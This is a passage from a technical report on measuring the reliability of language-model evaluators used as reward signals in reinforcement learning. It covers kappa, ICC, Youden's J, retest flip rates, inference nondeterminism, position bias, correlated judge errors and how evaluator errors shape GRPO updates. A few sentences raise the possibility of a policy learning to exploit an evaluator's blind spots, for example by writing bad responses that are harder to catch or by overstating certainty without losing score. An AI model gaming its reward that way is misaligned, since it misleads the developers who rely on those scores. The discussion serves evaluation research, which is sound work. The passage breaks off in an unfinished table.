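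$$\sigma^2_{\text{response}} = \frac{MS_{\text{response}} - MS_{\text{error}}}{k} \qquad \sigma^2_{\text{error}} = MS_{\text{error}}$$

The four rollouts received scores of 7, 5, 5 and 3 the first time and 6, 5, 6 and 3 the second. The mean squares are 4.33 between rollouts and 0.33 for the residual. The response variance is 2, the error variance is 0.33, and the consistency ICC is 0.86.

Generalizability theory divides the error by source, which shows what would reduce it. If $n_e$ evaluators each score every response $n_p$ times, the reliability of the average score is

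$$G = \frac{\sigma^2_{\text{response}}}{\sigma^2_{\text{response}} + \dfrac{\sigma^2_{\text{quirk}}}{n_e} + \dfrac{\sigma^2_{\text{noise}}}{n_e n_p}}$$

Quirk variance comes from an evaluator's stable preference for particular responses, and noise variance comes from changes in its scores between passes. Suppose the response variance is 0.5, the quirk variance 0.3 and the noise variance 0.2. One evaluator scoring once has a reliability of 0.50. Ten passes by the same evaluator raise it to only 0.61, while one pass each by two evaluators raises it to 0.67 if their quirks are unrelated. Language models often share quirks, so the gain from a second model is probably smaller.

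An auditor with only one evaluator cannot distinguish the evaluator's consistent biases from real quality, because both recur each time it scores the same outputs. In this example, re-scoring would give a reliability estimate of 0.80 instead of 0.50.

### What the thresholds rest on

Published thresholds are mostly conventions. *Diagnostic Performances of an Occupational Burnout Detection Method Designed for Healthcare Professionals* uses the best-known bands for kappa, by Landis and Koch, who called their divisions arbitrary. In these bands, 0.41 to 0.60 is moderate agreement, 0.61 to 0.80 is substantial, and anything higher is almost perfect. *Reliability and Validity Assessment of the Observation of Human-Animal Interaction for Research* (Guérin, Gabriels and colleagues, 2018) uses stricter bands, in which agreement is moderate above 0.60, strong above 0.80 and excellent above 0.90. A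 kappa of 0.67 is only moderate on this stricter scale, though Landis and Koch would call it substantial.

For Krippendorff's alpha, *Darwin's tales*, a study of children's books about evolution, uses the common cut-offs of 0.67 for acceptable and 0.80 for reliable agreement. The first allows up to about a third of the disagreement expected by chance, and the second up to a fifth. For the ICC, *High-Frequency Ultrasound in Diagnosis and Treatment of Non-Melanoma Skin Cancer* classifies values from 0.50 to 0.75 as moderate, from 0.75 to 0.90 as good, and above 0.90 as excellent. None of these cut-offs was developed for model training.

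A threshold for training could rest on how often the evaluator puts two responses to the same prompt in the right order. If true quality and error are both normally distributed and the comparison has reliability $\rho$, that share is

$$\frac{1}{2} + \frac{\arcsin\sqrt{\rho}}{\pi}$$

An evaluator with a reliability of 0.50 puts 75% of pairs in the right order. That rises to 82% at a reliability of 0.70, 85% at 0.80 and 90% at 0.90. Developers can weigh these percentages against the cost of a second evaluator more easily than they could a word like "substantial".

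### Why kappa falls when the policy improves

Kappa depends on the responses being judged as well as on the evaluator. Suppose an evaluator rejects 5% of good responses and accepts 10% of bad ones, so Youden's $J$ is 0.85. It judges each response twice, and its mistakes on the two passes are independent. The table shows how kappa between the two passes changes as the policy improves and the evaluator stays the same.

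| Share of good responses | Percent agreement | Kappa | $J$ | Rejected responses that are bad |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 82% | 0.28 | 0.85 | 99.7% |
| 50% | 86% | 0.72 | 0.85 | 95% |
| 80% | 89% | 0.67 | 0.85 | 82% |
| 95% | 90% | 0.41 | 0.85 | 49% |

If $p$ is the share of good responses and $q$ is the share that the evaluator passes, then

$$\kappa = \frac{p(1-p)\,J^2}{q(1-q)}$$

When nearly every response is good, chance agreement is high. When 95% of responses are good, two unrelated sets of verdicts with the same pass rate would agree 83% of the time, which leaves little room for agreement above chance. An auditor who plotted kappa over this run would see it rise, then drop from 0.72 to 0.41, and might well conclude that the evaluator had drifted.

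Kappa also depends on how common each rating is when the raters are human. *Challenges and Misinterpretations of Cohen's Kappa in Agreement Studies in Ophthalmology* uses data in which two examiners agreed on 53 of 60 eyes, with 52 joint "yes" ratings and one joint "no". Kappa was 0.18. Rebalancing the agreements to 27 and 26, with the same seven disagreements, raised it to 0.77.

The evaluator's rejections have become less trustworthy, and the low kappa reflects this. In the last row of the table, about half of the responses it rejects are good. But kappa alone doesn't show whether the evaluator or the mix of responses caused this.

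Some alternatives to kappa stay higher when one category dominates. Prevalence- and bias-adjusted kappa, which for two categories is $2p_o - 1$, is 0.77 for both versions of the eye data. Gwet's AC1 also stays close to percent agreement. *A comparison of Cohen's Kappa and Gwet's AC1 when calculating inter-rater reliability* reports one comparison in which kappa was 0 and AC1 was 0.89. But an evaluator that passes almost everything gets a high value on both alternatives, even if it never catches a bad response.

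$J$ avoids both problems, but it requires trusted labels. *Balanced Accuracy* (Collot, Fraser and colleagues, 2025) recommends $J$, or an equivalent rescaling, for choosing judges that compare models. It shows that the difference in pass rates a judge reports is $J$ times the true difference. If the share of good responses rises from 50% to 95%, the evaluator in the table reports a rise from 52.5% to 90.75%, which is 0.85 times the true rise.

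They also give an example in which choosing by accuracy or macro-F1 leads to the wrong judge. Of 1,000 responses, 8.3% broke a rule. Judge A caught 76% of the violations and cleared 85% of the acceptable responses, while judge B caught 57% and cleared 92%. Judge B had higher accuracy (0.90 to 0.85) and higher macro-F1, but judge A had the higher $J$ (0.61 to 0.49).

$J$ stays constant only while the two error rates do. If the policy learns to write bad responses that are harder to catch, $J$ will fall, as it should. $J$ is also hard to estimate late in a run. A random sample of 200 rollouts, 95% of them good, contains about ten bad ones, so an estimated false-positive rate of 10% would have a standard error of more than nine percentage points. Auditors may need to oversample bad responses and then correct for the oversampling.

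### Reliability within prompts

Some prompts are easier than others, so an evaluator may give high scores to answers about sunburn and low scores to answers about drug interactions. Its scores will then look very consistent across the whole dataset, even if it can barely distinguish one sunburn answer from another. Group-relative training subtracts each prompt's average score, which removes these differences between prompts.

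Suppose differences between prompts contribute a variance of 9, true differences between rollouts for the same prompt contribute 0.5, and error contributes 0.5. Then

$$\rho_{\text{overall}} = \frac{9 + 0.5}{9 + 0.5 + 0.5} = 0.95 \qquad \rho_{\text{within}} = \frac{0.5}{0.5 + 0.5} = 0.50$$

The ordering formula implies that the evaluator correctly orders about 93% of pairs from different prompts, but only 75% of pairs from the same prompt. Averaging four passes with independent errors would raise the within-prompt reliability to 0.80, and reaching 0.90 would take nine passes. Someone who looked only at the 0.95 coefficient would see no reason to run a second pass.

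*When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (Landesberg, 2026) reports a gap of this kind in real data. OpenAI's GPT-5 scored four responses to each of 5,000 prompts, and Landesberg compared its scores with reference scores. The correlation was 0.47 across all responses but 0.27 within prompts. Differences between prompts made up 74% of the variance in GPT-5's scores and 81% in the reference scores. These figures imply that agreement within prompts contributed only about 0.06 of the overall 0.47. Choosing the response GPT-5 scored highest for each prompt achieved 21% of the improvement over random choice that perfect choice would have achieved.

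Landesberg measured agreement with a reference, which is closer to accuracy than to reliability. The study did not train a policy, and its four responses came from different model sizes and system prompts. Rollouts from a single policy may be more alike and therefore harder to rank.

Ties were part of the problem. GPT-5 could use any score from 0 to 100 but used only about 20 values, and in two-thirds of the pairs of similar candidates it gave both the same score. Landesberg then had it compare 7,000 pairs directly. On the 3,662 pairs where its separate scores had tied but the reference preferred one candidate, its direct comparisons were 78.5% accurate, so it could often detect differences that its scores didn't show. Ties also make stability misleading, since an evaluator that gives every rollout in a group a 7 both times it scores them is perfectly consistent but provides no training signal.

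To compute within-prompt reliability, an auditor can apply the mean-square formulas to each prompt's rollouts and pool the variances across prompts before dividing. Averaging per-prompt coefficients works badly because a group of equally good rollouts has a reliability of zero even if the evaluator's errors are small.

The pooled figure has a problem similar to the base-rate problem, because it depends on how much the rollouts vary as well as on evaluator error. If the policy's rollouts become more alike and their true variance falls from 0.5 to 0.1, reliability falls from 0.50 to 0.17 even though evaluator error is unchanged. The standard error of measurement, which is the square root of the error variance, stays at 0.71 points. Plotting both lets an auditor see whether reliability fell because the evaluator became noisier or because the rollouts became more similar.

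### Item response models

If a small edit to the grading prompt lowers kappa, the evaluator may have become stricter, or it may have become worse at telling good responses from bad. Item response theory, which test designers use to separate the difficulty of exam questions from the ability of students, can distinguish the two. *Diagnosing the Reliability of LLM-as-a-Judge via Item Response Theory*, from February 2026, applies it to judges that give ratings on a scale. The probability that response $j$ gets a rating of at least $k$ under version $p$ of the grading prompt is

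$$P(Y_{pj} \geq k) = \frac{1}{1 + \exp\left(-a_p(\theta_j - b_{pk})\right)}$$

Here $\theta_j$ is the response's underlying quality, which is the same for all versions of the prompt. The threshold $b_{pk}$ is the quality at which the response has an even chance of reaching rating $k$, and $a_p$ is how sharply the judge discriminates.

If the threshold for a 4 is 0.5 and the discrimination is 2, a good response with $\theta = 1$ has a 73% chance of getting at least a 4, and a poor one with $\theta = -1$ has a 5% chance. A stricter prompt that moves the threshold to 1 lowers these chances to 50% and 2%. If the threshold stays at 0.5 but the discrimination falls to 0.5, the chances become 56% and 32%, and the judge has lost much of its ability to separate the two responses.

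The method fits this model to ratings under the original prompt and three trivial variants, which contain typos, extra line breaks or synonyms. It then computes two diagnostics. Marginal reliability is the share of variance in estimated quality that isn't estimation error:

$$\rho = \frac{\text{Var}(\hat\theta)}{\text{Var}(\hat\theta) + \text{mean error variance}}$$

The cut-off is 0.70, a convention from psychological testing. The other diagnostic is prompt consistency, $C_V$. For each of the four versions of the prompt, the method computes the variance in estimated quality among responses with the same rating. $C_V$ is the standard deviation of these four variances divided by their mean, and it should be below 0.10. The paper takes this limit from analytical chemistry and clinical epidemiology, and adds that at 0.10 at least 75% of values must lie within 20% of the mean. But those values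 are the four variances, so the guarantee is little help in judging how far an individual score might move.

The two diagnostics can reveal different faults in judges on the same task. When rating whether summaries were consistent with their source articles, GPT-4o passed both tests, with a $C_V$ of 0.05 and a reliability of 0.91. GPT-4o-mini had a good reliability of 0.88 but a $C_V$ of 0.92, so trivial edits to the prompt changed how it used the scale. Gemini 2.5 Flash used the scale consistently across these edits, with a $C_V$ of 0.07, but its reliability was only 0.55.

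The conference slides for *Diagnosing the Reliability of LLM-as-a-Judge via Item Response Theory* suggest more detailed instructions and written reasoning when $C_V$ is high, and a different rating scale when reliability is low. On average over the criteria, detailed instructions lowered $C_V$ for all seven judges, but adding written reasoning raised it again for three of them. The largest increase was for GPT-4o-mini, from 0.15 to 0.33.

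The gain from a five-point scale looks larger on the slides than it was. Gemini's average reliability on the original scales, 0.71, includes two yes-or-no criteria that the average for the new scale leaves out. On the three criteria in both averages, its reliability rose from 0.81 to 0.92.

The model estimates $\theta$ from the judge's own ratings. If a judge prefers long answers under every version of its prompt, the estimated quality will partly reflect length, and both diagnostics can still look excellent. The model also has no separate term for the prompt that a response answers, so differences between these prompts can inflate $\rho$, as they do other coefficients.

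### Stable verdicts that miss a change of meaning

Any measure of agreement shows only whether an evaluator gives the same verdict when nothing important has changed, not whether the verdict changes when it should. An evaluator that passes every response agrees with itself 100% of the time. Its kappa is undefined because expected agreement is also 100%, but an evaluator that is nearly as unresponsive can still have an ordinary-looking coefficient.

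*A Judge Should Know What Changed* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, August 2026) measured both properties. Seven language models judged whether scientific claims went further than their evidence. A judge's invariance, $S$, is the share of edits altering only formatting, tone or word order that left its verdict unchanged. Its sensitivity, $R$, is the share of edits making the claim overreach that changed its verdict. Three people labelled all 478 edited pairs, and the study counted only those where a majority confirmed the edit's intended effect.

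To compare the judges fairly, the researchers asked each for a graded score and chose the cut-off themselves so that $S$ was at least 0.90. On average, $S$ was 0.945 and $R$ was 0.319, meaning the judges almost always ignored changes that didn't matter but missed about two-thirds of those that did. The most sensitive judge, Claude Haiku 4.5, had an $R$ of 0.561. Llama 4 Scout had an $S$ of 0.979 and an $R$ of 0.093, so it would have looked like one of the best judges if only stability had been checked.

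The judges caught 38% of edits that widened a claim's scope, such as replacing "this basin" with "all basins", and 26% of edits that made a claim more certain. They caught the removal of a hedge such as "may" least often, at 21%. Medical rubrics could have the same weakness. If an evaluator gives equal credit to "this can lead to leg ulcers" and "this leads to leg ulcers", a policy can overstate the risk without lowering its score. Chen and colleagues did not train a policy, so it is an open question whether one would learn to do this.

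The exact figures depend on the design. Requiring high invariance limits how sensitive a judge can be, and the seven judges were mostly small or inexpensive models. The invariance figure may also be too high. The researchers dropped both types of edit that lengthened a claim because the annotators couldn't agree on whether those edits preserved its meaning, and length is one of the features most likely to sway a judge.

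Testing a training evaluator this way requires a small set of paired responses for each important criterion, with one pair in which the edit changes only the style and another in which it removes the required fact, reverses it, or states it with more certainty. The near misses that a rubric author writes before training can supply many pairs of the second kind.

### What to report

Hallgren (2012), in *Computing Inter-Rater Reliability for Observational Data*, complains that many studies use the wrong statistic or leave out what readers need to interpret it. For an evaluator in a training run, a useful report would include:

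- **The sample.** This means the training steps that the rollouts came from, the number of prompts and rollouts per prompt, the number of passes, and the versions of the evaluator and grading prompt.
- **The counts behind each coefficient.** For yes-or-no verdicts, these are the numbers passed twice, failed twice and changed in each direction. Readers can compute percent agreement and kappa from them and see the base rate. Unreadable verdicts need their own count.
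- **Results for each criterion.** Guérin and colleagues had an overall kappa of 0.81 for one pair of coders but 0.16 for interactions with animals and objects. The coders were watching children before and after riding sessions, not with the horses, so the behaviour may have been too rare for a meaningful kappa.
- **Both error rates and $J$,** wherever trusted labels exist, with the number of good and bad responses behind them.
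- **The variances within prompts,** along with the resulting reliability, the standard error of measurement and the share of tied pairs.
- **The exact coefficient,** including the form of ICC or the distance measure used for alpha.
- **Confidence intervals.** Landesberg computed these by resampling whole prompts 1,000 times. Resampling single rollouts would treat responses to the same prompt as unrelated and could make the intervals too narrow.
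- **Invariance and sensitivity together,** with examples of the edits. Either figure alone can look excellent for an evaluator that pays no attention to the criterion.

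## Testing whether an evaluator repeats its own verdicts

In a retest, an evaluator scores the same responses a second time, and an auditor compares the two sets of scores. This needs no human labels, so it can be done at any point in training. If the evaluator changes its yes-or-no verdict on 16% of responses, one of the two verdicts on each of those responses must be wrong, so its error rate averaged over the two rounds is at least 8%. The actual rate may be higher, because the evaluator can make the same mistake twice.

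### Setting up a retest

The sample should consist of several stored rollouts per prompt, because training compares rollouts within a prompt. *Repository-Grounded Rubrics for Execution-Free Evaluation of Coding Agents* (2026) retested a judge of AI-written code in this way. For each of 100 programming tasks, it took the lowest-, median- and highest-scoring submissions and a reference solution, and the judge scored each of the 400 solutions five times. The study counted the tasks on which the four solutions kept the same order in every pair of runs. This consistency is close to what group-relative training needs. But solutions chosen to differ this much are easier to order than rollouts from a single policy, so an auditor should pick rollouts at random.

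The rubric, grading prompt, model version, sampling settings and parser all have to stay the same. If a system writes a new rubric for each evaluation, the auditor should reuse the old one, since a new one may contain different requirements. Response caching has to be off, or the server may return a stored answer instead of judging again. Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026) disabled caching for this reason in *Reliability without Validity*, their study of 21 judges.

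A few passes are enough to estimate a reliability coefficient. Haldar and Hockenmaier (2025), in *Rating Roulette*, tried up to ten passes and settled on three because the number made no significant difference. Finding the responses on which an evaluator gives inconsistent verdicts takes more passes. If the evaluator gives the less common verdict 10% of the time on such responses, three passes will all agree on 73% of them, and ten passes will all agree on 35%.

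The auditor can then change one factor at a time. In *LLM Judges as Raters*, the judges scored every essay three times under the main settings, and further sets of scores used a temperature of 0 or a paraphrased rubric. The auditor needs to repeat the scoring under each changed condition to separate the effect of new wording from the ordinary variation between passes.

### Why identical calls give different verdicts

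A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or part of a word) and then draws one. The temperature setting controls how random the draw is. At temperature 1, the model draws according to these probabilities. At 0, it always takes the most probable token, so in theory the same input always produces the same output.

Yagubyan (2026), in *The Coin Flip Judge?*, tested how much lowering the temperature helps a model repeat its verdicts. Two small OpenAI models, GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4.1-mini, repeatedly chose the better of two answers to each of 29 questions. At a temperature of 1, 13.3% of GPT-4o-mini's verdicts and 13.9% of GPT-4.1-mini's differed from that model's most common verdict on the same question. At a temperature of 0, the figures fell to 2.8% and 7.9%.

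Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, from September 2025, explains why some variation remains. Computers round numbers, so the order of additions can change a sum. Adding 0.1 to 10²⁰ and then subtracting 10²⁰ gives 0, because rounding removes the 0.1, but subtracting 10²⁰ from itself and then adding 0.1 gives 0.1. Model servers process many requests together and split up long sums differently depending on how many requests are in the batch. The output for one request therefore depends on how busy the server is.

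The differences are tiny, but they can change which of two almost equally probable tokens the model picks, and the rest of the text depends on that token. Thinking Machines Lab asked Qwen3-235B, a large open-weight model, to describe the physicist Richard Feynman 1,000 times at temperature 0. It produced 80 different texts, and the most common one appeared 78 times. All 1,000 responses were identical for the first 102 tokens. Then 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight as "New York City".

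This experiment involved ordinary writing, and two differently worded assessments can end in the same verdict. An evaluator that outputs only a verdict also has far fewer tokens at which its output could diverge than one that reasons at length. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* found that batch size, the number of GPUs and the GPU version all changed models' responses, most of all for reasoning models.

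In *Pinned and Still Unstable*, Ayyagari (2026) ran four judges ten times each at temperature 0 on one cloud platform. On Arena-Hard, a benchmark of 500 user prompts, Claude Haiku 4.5 flipped 0.13% of its verdicts, Gemini 2.5 Pro 4.9%, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 between 5% and 10%. Gemini's flip rate was about 40% on the comparisons where its verdict changed at all, which implies that its verdict changed on roughly one in eight comparisons. Rounding is the likely explanation, but Ayyagari did not isolate the cause.

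Output format was a separate problem. In one pilot, the parser could not read about 24% of Gemini 2.5 Pro's verdicts, so Ayyagari switched to an interface that forces the model to return its verdict in a fixed format.

Developers who run their own evaluator can remove the rounding effect by fixing the order of the sums. With this change, all 1,000 of Thinking Machines Lab's texts were identical, but a speed test took 42 seconds instead of 26. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) reports a smaller average slowdown of about 34%. LMSYS's software also accepts a random seed for each request, which makes verdicts repeatable at temperatures above 0.

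Turning off sampling makes an evaluator's verdicts repeatable, which makes an audit easier but doesn't make the verdicts more accurate. A response that the evaluator would pass 60% of the time with sampling on will always pass or always fail with it off. Haldar and Hockenmaier conclude that turning off sampling reduces agreement with people, but their evidence is weak. On a test of whether summaries contradict their source articles, it lowered accuracy by 0.2 to 0.7 points, which is no more than the standard deviation between runs with sampling on.

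### Answer order, prompt wording and neighbouring criteria

A judge that compares two responses may favour whichever comes first, or whichever comes second. An ordinary retest can't reveal this bias because it keeps the responses in the same order, so the auditor has to swap them.

Norman and colleagues tested 16 of their judges for both retest reliability and position bias. They define position bias as how far the first position's share of wins is from one half when every pair is shown in both orders. Qwen 3 8B had a retest reliability of 0.992 and a position bias of 0.192, and Gemini 2.5 Flash had 0.988 and 0.125. These were the only two judges with a reliability above 0.95 and a bias above 0.10, so the problem was uncommon, but it could not have been detected from their retest scores. Claude Opus 4.6 had a bias of 0.004.

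Yagubyan's flip rates partly reflect answer order too, because the order varied at random between trials. A judge that always picked the first answer would have flipped about half the time, though it would never flip on identical input. The average flip rate of 13.6% therefore overestimates how often judges flip when the input stays exactly the same.

Answer order can't affect an evaluator that scores one response at a time, but the wording of the prompt can. Yagubyan gave both judges a second prompt with the same meaning on ten of the questions, and the most common verdict changed in five of the 20 combinations of judge and question. Each prompt had 20 trials per question, so chance explains less of this than it would in a comparison of single verdicts, though it could still have changed the result on the closest questions.

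The other criteria in a call can also affect a verdict. *Mitigating Rubric Interference in LLM Judges via On-Policy Self-Distillation* (2026) varied which criteria appeared together, and only a third of samples got fully consistent verdicts. This is compatible with the finding that judging criteria together or separately makes little difference to overall agreement with experts, because changes in opposite directions cancel out in an average, and one changed verdict makes a whole sample inconsistent.

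During training, the evaluator normally grades all rollouts for a prompt with the same rubric, so some of this interference may affect them equally. Editing a rubric is riskier because rewording one criterion can change the verdicts on unchanged criteria. Whoever edits a rubric should therefore retest all of it.

### How consistent evaluators are

The table compares the main studies. It includes *ListQA* (2026), a benchmark of questions whose answers are lists, because its judge was GPT-OSS-120B, the better of the two evaluators that Mahmoud and colleagues used in training. MT-Bench is a set of conversations in which a judge picks the better of two chatbots.

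| Study | Judges | Passes | Temperature | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Haldar and Hockenmaier | Llama 3.1 70B, a DeepSeek-R1 distillation, Qwen3-32B | 3 | Sampling on | Alpha of 0.265, 0.507 and 0.563 on MT-Bench |
| Yagubyan | GPT-4o-mini, GPT-4.1-mini | 50 | 1 | 13.6% of verdicts differ from the most common one |
| Norman and colleagues | 16 models released from 2024 to 2026 | 3 to 5 | 0 | Mean retest reliability of 0.943 on MT-Bench |
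| Ayyagari | Gemini 2.5 Pro and three Claude models | 10 | 0 | 0.13% to 9.7% of verdicts flip, depending on the judge |
| *ListQA* | GPT-OSS-120B | 5 | 0.7 | 86% to 90% of samples get the same score every time |

The judges in the first two rows date from 2024 and early 2025, so their figures are weak evidence about current evaluators. Norman and colleagues tested models including Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6, both from February 2026. Gemini 3.1 Pro had a retest reliability of 0.977 on MT-Bench and 0.978 on JudgeBench, a harder benchmark with objectively correct answers. But Norman and colleagues suppressed the models' written reasoning, and an evaluator that writes out its reasoning may be less stable. We also can't attribute the higher figures entirely to better models, because the studies used different temperatures.

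Researchers still have newer models repeat their judgments. *Into the Unknown* (2026), a benchmark in which AI agents write scientific papers, has GPT-6 Astra grade each paper four times.

Most flipped verdicts usually come from a minority of close cases. In Yagubyan's study, the average flip rate was 2.9% on 14 of the questions and 23.6% on the other 15. Yagubyan deliberately used answers of similar quality, which scored 9.3 and 9.4 out of 10 on average. Answers this close are a hard test for a benchmark judge, but rollouts from one policy may be just as close.

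Average scores can hide changes in individual scores. When GPT-OSS-120B re-scored 9,045 answers from each of three models, the models' average scores moved by at most 0.0017 on a scale from 0 to 1, although 10% to 14% of the answers changed score at least once. Gemini 2.5 Pro also put the same models at the top of Ayyagari's rankings in all ten runs. That much stability is enough for a leaderboard, but a training run also uses the score of each response, so the auditor needs to know how many individual scores changed.

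A sufficiently exact rubric may remove most of the problem. In *Grading Needs a Rubric, Not Intelligence* (2026), judges graded exam answers against rubrics that included the official answer, and the choice of judge accounted for only 0.2% of the variance in scores. Without the rubric, scores rose and differed more between judges. Many open-ended tasks have no official answer, but when a criterion that produces inconsistent verdicts could be more precise, rewriting it takes fewer resources than judging every response several times.

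### What averaging gains and costs

If an evaluator's errors are independent from one pass to the next, averaging $k$ passes leaves the real differences between responses intact and divides the error variance by $k$. The Spearman–Brown formula gives the reliability of the average, $\rho_k$, from the reliability of one judgment, $\rho$:

$$\rho_k = \frac{k\rho}{1 + (k-1)\rho}$$

If one judgment has a reliability of 0.5, four judgments combined have a reliability of 2/2.5, or 0.8. The second judgment adds the most, raising reliability to 0.67, and each further one adds less.

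Judging each rollout four times costs about four times as much as judging it once. Liu and colleagues' run had about 9.8 million rollouts, so it would need about 39 million judgments. If each call contains 2,000 tokens of input, the input for a single pass would cost about $3,000 with GPT-OSS-120B and $98,000 with Claude Opus 4.6, at the April 2026 list prices that Norman and colleagues give. Four passes would cost about $12,000 and $393,000, respectively. Any reasoning the evaluator writes would add to these costs. Scoring would also take longer unless the developers added machines.

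When verdicts are yes or no, the program can take a majority vote of three with fewer calls. It has the evaluator judge every response twice and asks for a third verdict only if the first two differ, since a third vote can't overturn two that agree. For a response on which the evaluator gives the less common verdict 10% of the time, this takes 2.18 calls on average, and the majority vote gives that verdict only 2.8% of the time.

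Evaluators that give numerical scores can average the possible scores within a single call, weighting each by its probability, as Liu and colleagues did for their rewards. This removes the randomness of sampling the final score, but not the variation in any reasoning the evaluator writes first, because different reasoning leads to different probabilities.

Close cases need many more votes. In Yagubyan's data, a single verdict matched the most common verdict from 50 trials 86.6% of the time, and on average a majority of 11 votes raised this to 95%. The 15 less stable questions needed 15 votes to reach even 90%. If an evaluator prefers one response 60% of the time, a majority of 11 votes will favour that response only 75% of the time. Matching the 50-trial verdict shows that the vote has settled, but the verdict may still be wrong.

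The rule for combining verdicts can reduce one kind of error more than another. *Into the Unknown* credits a criterion only if at least three of the four verdicts are positive. If an evaluator had false-positive and false-negative rates of 20% each and its errors were independent, this rule would cut the false-positive rate to 2.7% but the false-negative rate only to 18%. The rule could therefore suit a training run in which undeserved credit is the bigger danger.

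All these calculations assume that each new judgment brings new errors, but repeated calls to one evaluator share any misreading it makes every time, such as taking "complications" to mean leg ulcers. The gain in accuracy from repeated calls can therefore be modest. In Haldar and Hockenmaier's results on the summary test, a majority vote of three runs was 1.2 to 2.5 points more accurate than one run.

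### Why a panel of different models helps less than expected

In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) estimated that nine judges provide about two votes' worth of information, so using several models to catch one another's misreadings may help less than their number suggests. Nine models from seven developers labelled 1,000 pairs of sentences by whether the first implied the second, contradicted it or did neither. A hundred people had labelled each pair, and Kohli counted a model's label as an error if it differed from their most common answer.

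The models often made errors on the same pairs. The average correlation between two models' errors, $\bar\phi$, was 0.391. A formula from survey sampling converts this into an effective number of independent judges:

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{k}{1 + (k-1)\bar\phi}$$

For nine judges it gives 9/4.13, or 2.18. Adding judges cannot raise the result above $1/\bar\phi$, about 2.6, and the first five already give 1.96.

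Replacing $k$ with $n_{\text{eff}}$ in the Spearman–Brown formula shows how shared errors affect the reliability of an average. The table assumes a single-judge reliability of 0.5. Kohli measured errors in labels, so applying the same correlation to numerical scores is only an illustration.

| Judges | Reliability if errors are independent | Reliability if errors correlate at 0.391 |
|---|---|---|
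| 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 2 | 0.67 | 0.59 |
| 4 | 0.80 | 0.65 |
| 9 | 0.90 | 0.69 |
| Unlimited | 1.00 | 0.72 |

In Kohli's main test, the panel's majority vote was right on 72.0% of pairs and the best single judge on 71.8%. On a second dataset, the best judge was right on 84.2% and the panel on 77.7%. Someone without trusted labels wouldn't know which judge was best, so a panel can still be a reasonable protection against picking a bad one. But its unanimous verdicts are less reliable than they seem. When all nine models agreed, they were wrong 9.1% of the time, whereas independent judges would have been wrong about 0.02% of the time.

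Kohli tested whether the models erred on sentences that are ambiguous to people as well. Differences in difficulty explained only 7% to 14% of the gap between the panel's accuracy and that of independent judges. On the 179 pairs where at least 80% of the people agreed, the effective number of judges was still only 2.67. Groups of ten human labels on the main dataset were worth 5.8 independent ones, though this estimate treats the annotators as interchangeable.

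The usual ways to make judges more varied had little effect. Different prompts and a higher temperature left the effective number almost unchanged, and written reasoning lowered it to 1.94. Choosing models from different companies didn't help much either, since the three highest correlations were all between models from different companies. The highest was 0.60, between Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro.

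These were classification tasks, and errors in rubric scoring may be less correlated. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) found a somewhat higher effective number, 3.51, for ten open-weight judges of preferences between responses. Two of these judges were trained the same way except for the random seed. Their errors correlated at 0.36 to 0.39, compared with an average of 0.24 between different models, so a retrained copy of an evaluator is a less independent check than a different model.

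The study also shows that an auditor can draw the wrong conclusion from a panel by counting each vote as a separate observation. In samples of 100 response pairs, a test that pooled all the judges' votes found a significant difference 79% of the time, compared with 52% for a test that counted each pair once.

Attempts to combine votes better have had mixed results. The methods that Kohli considered stable closed at most 11% of the gap to independent voting. Gupta and Joshi cite another method that accounts for the influences judges share, and it beat majority voting on most benchmarks. According to their survey, nobody had tested either approach in reinforcement learning by September 2026.

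Before paying for a second evaluator, developers can check whether its errors differ from the first one's by having both score the same trusted labelled sample and computing the correlation between their errors. In Kohli's data, the estimate of the effective number of independent evaluators stabilised after about 200 items. Two evaluators are equivalent to 1.44 independent ones when the correlation is 0.39, and to 1.82 when it is 0.10. A slightly less accurate model that makes different mistakes can therefore be the better addition.

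## How evaluator errors reach the policy

An evaluator's scores affect the policy only through the advantages, so the damage from a wrong score depends on the other scores in its group. The same mistake can reverse an update, weaken it, or have no effect.

### From error rates to advantages

*Rate or Fate?* (Rad, Filom and colleagues, 2026) works out how an evaluator's false-positive rate $f_+$ and false-negative rate $f_-$ affect training with GRPO. The evaluator gives each response a reward of 1 or 0, and $p$ is the share of good responses to a prompt.

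On average, a good response earns $1 - f_-$ and a bad one earns $f_+$. The difference between them is Youden's index:

$$(1 - f_-) - f_+ = J$$

The average reward over all responses to the prompt is

$$q = p(1 - f_-) + (1-p)f_+ = f_+ + pJ$$

Since every reward is 0 or 1, the standard deviation is $\sigma = \sqrt{q(1-q)}$. GRPO subtracts $q$ from each reward and divides by $\sigma$, so the average advantages are

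$$A_{\text{good}} = \frac{(1-p)J}{\sigma} \qquad A_{\text{bad}} = -\frac{pJ}{\sigma} \qquad A_{\text{good}} - A_{\text{bad}} = \frac{J}{\sigma}$$

Suppose half the responses are good, and the evaluator accepts 20% of the bad ones and rejects 10% of the good ones. Then $J$ is 0.7, the average reward is 0.55 and $\sigma$ is 0.497. Good responses get an average advantage of +0.70 and bad ones −0.70, a gap of about 1.41. With no errors, the gap would be 2.0.

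These are averages. A good response that the evaluator wrongly rejects gets −1.11, the same as a bad response correctly rejected. Training still works because the evaluator accepts good responses more often than bad ones.

### Direction and speed of learning

In the simplest version of the model, the policy has one adjustable number, the log-odds of writing a good response. An average update moves it by the learning rate $\eta$ times $p(1-p)$ times the advantage gap. Converting log-odds back into a probability brings in $p(1-p)$ a second time, so the share of good responses changes at the rate

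$$\frac{dp}{dt} = \eta\,\frac{J}{\sigma}\,p^2(1-p)^2$$

Everything on the right except $J$ is positive, so good responses become more common when $J$ is positive and rarer when it is negative. If $J$ is zero, updates have no average direction, but the policy still changes because each group contains only a few rollouts, and chance differences between them push the policy one way or another. Rad and colleagues compare this to genetic drift in small populations.

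They summarise their result as "rate, not fate", meaning that an evaluator with a positive $J$ leads to the same final policy as a perfect one but takes longer. Their rule of thumb is that a $J$ of 0.5 roughly doubles the training needed. This rule leaves out $\sigma$, which matters a lot when nearly all responses are good or nearly all are bad. The table shows how fast the policy learns with three evaluators, each with a $J$ of 0.7, relative to a perfect evaluator.

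| Share of good responses | 20% false positives, 10% false negatives | 30% false positives only | 30% false negatives only |
|---|---|---|---|
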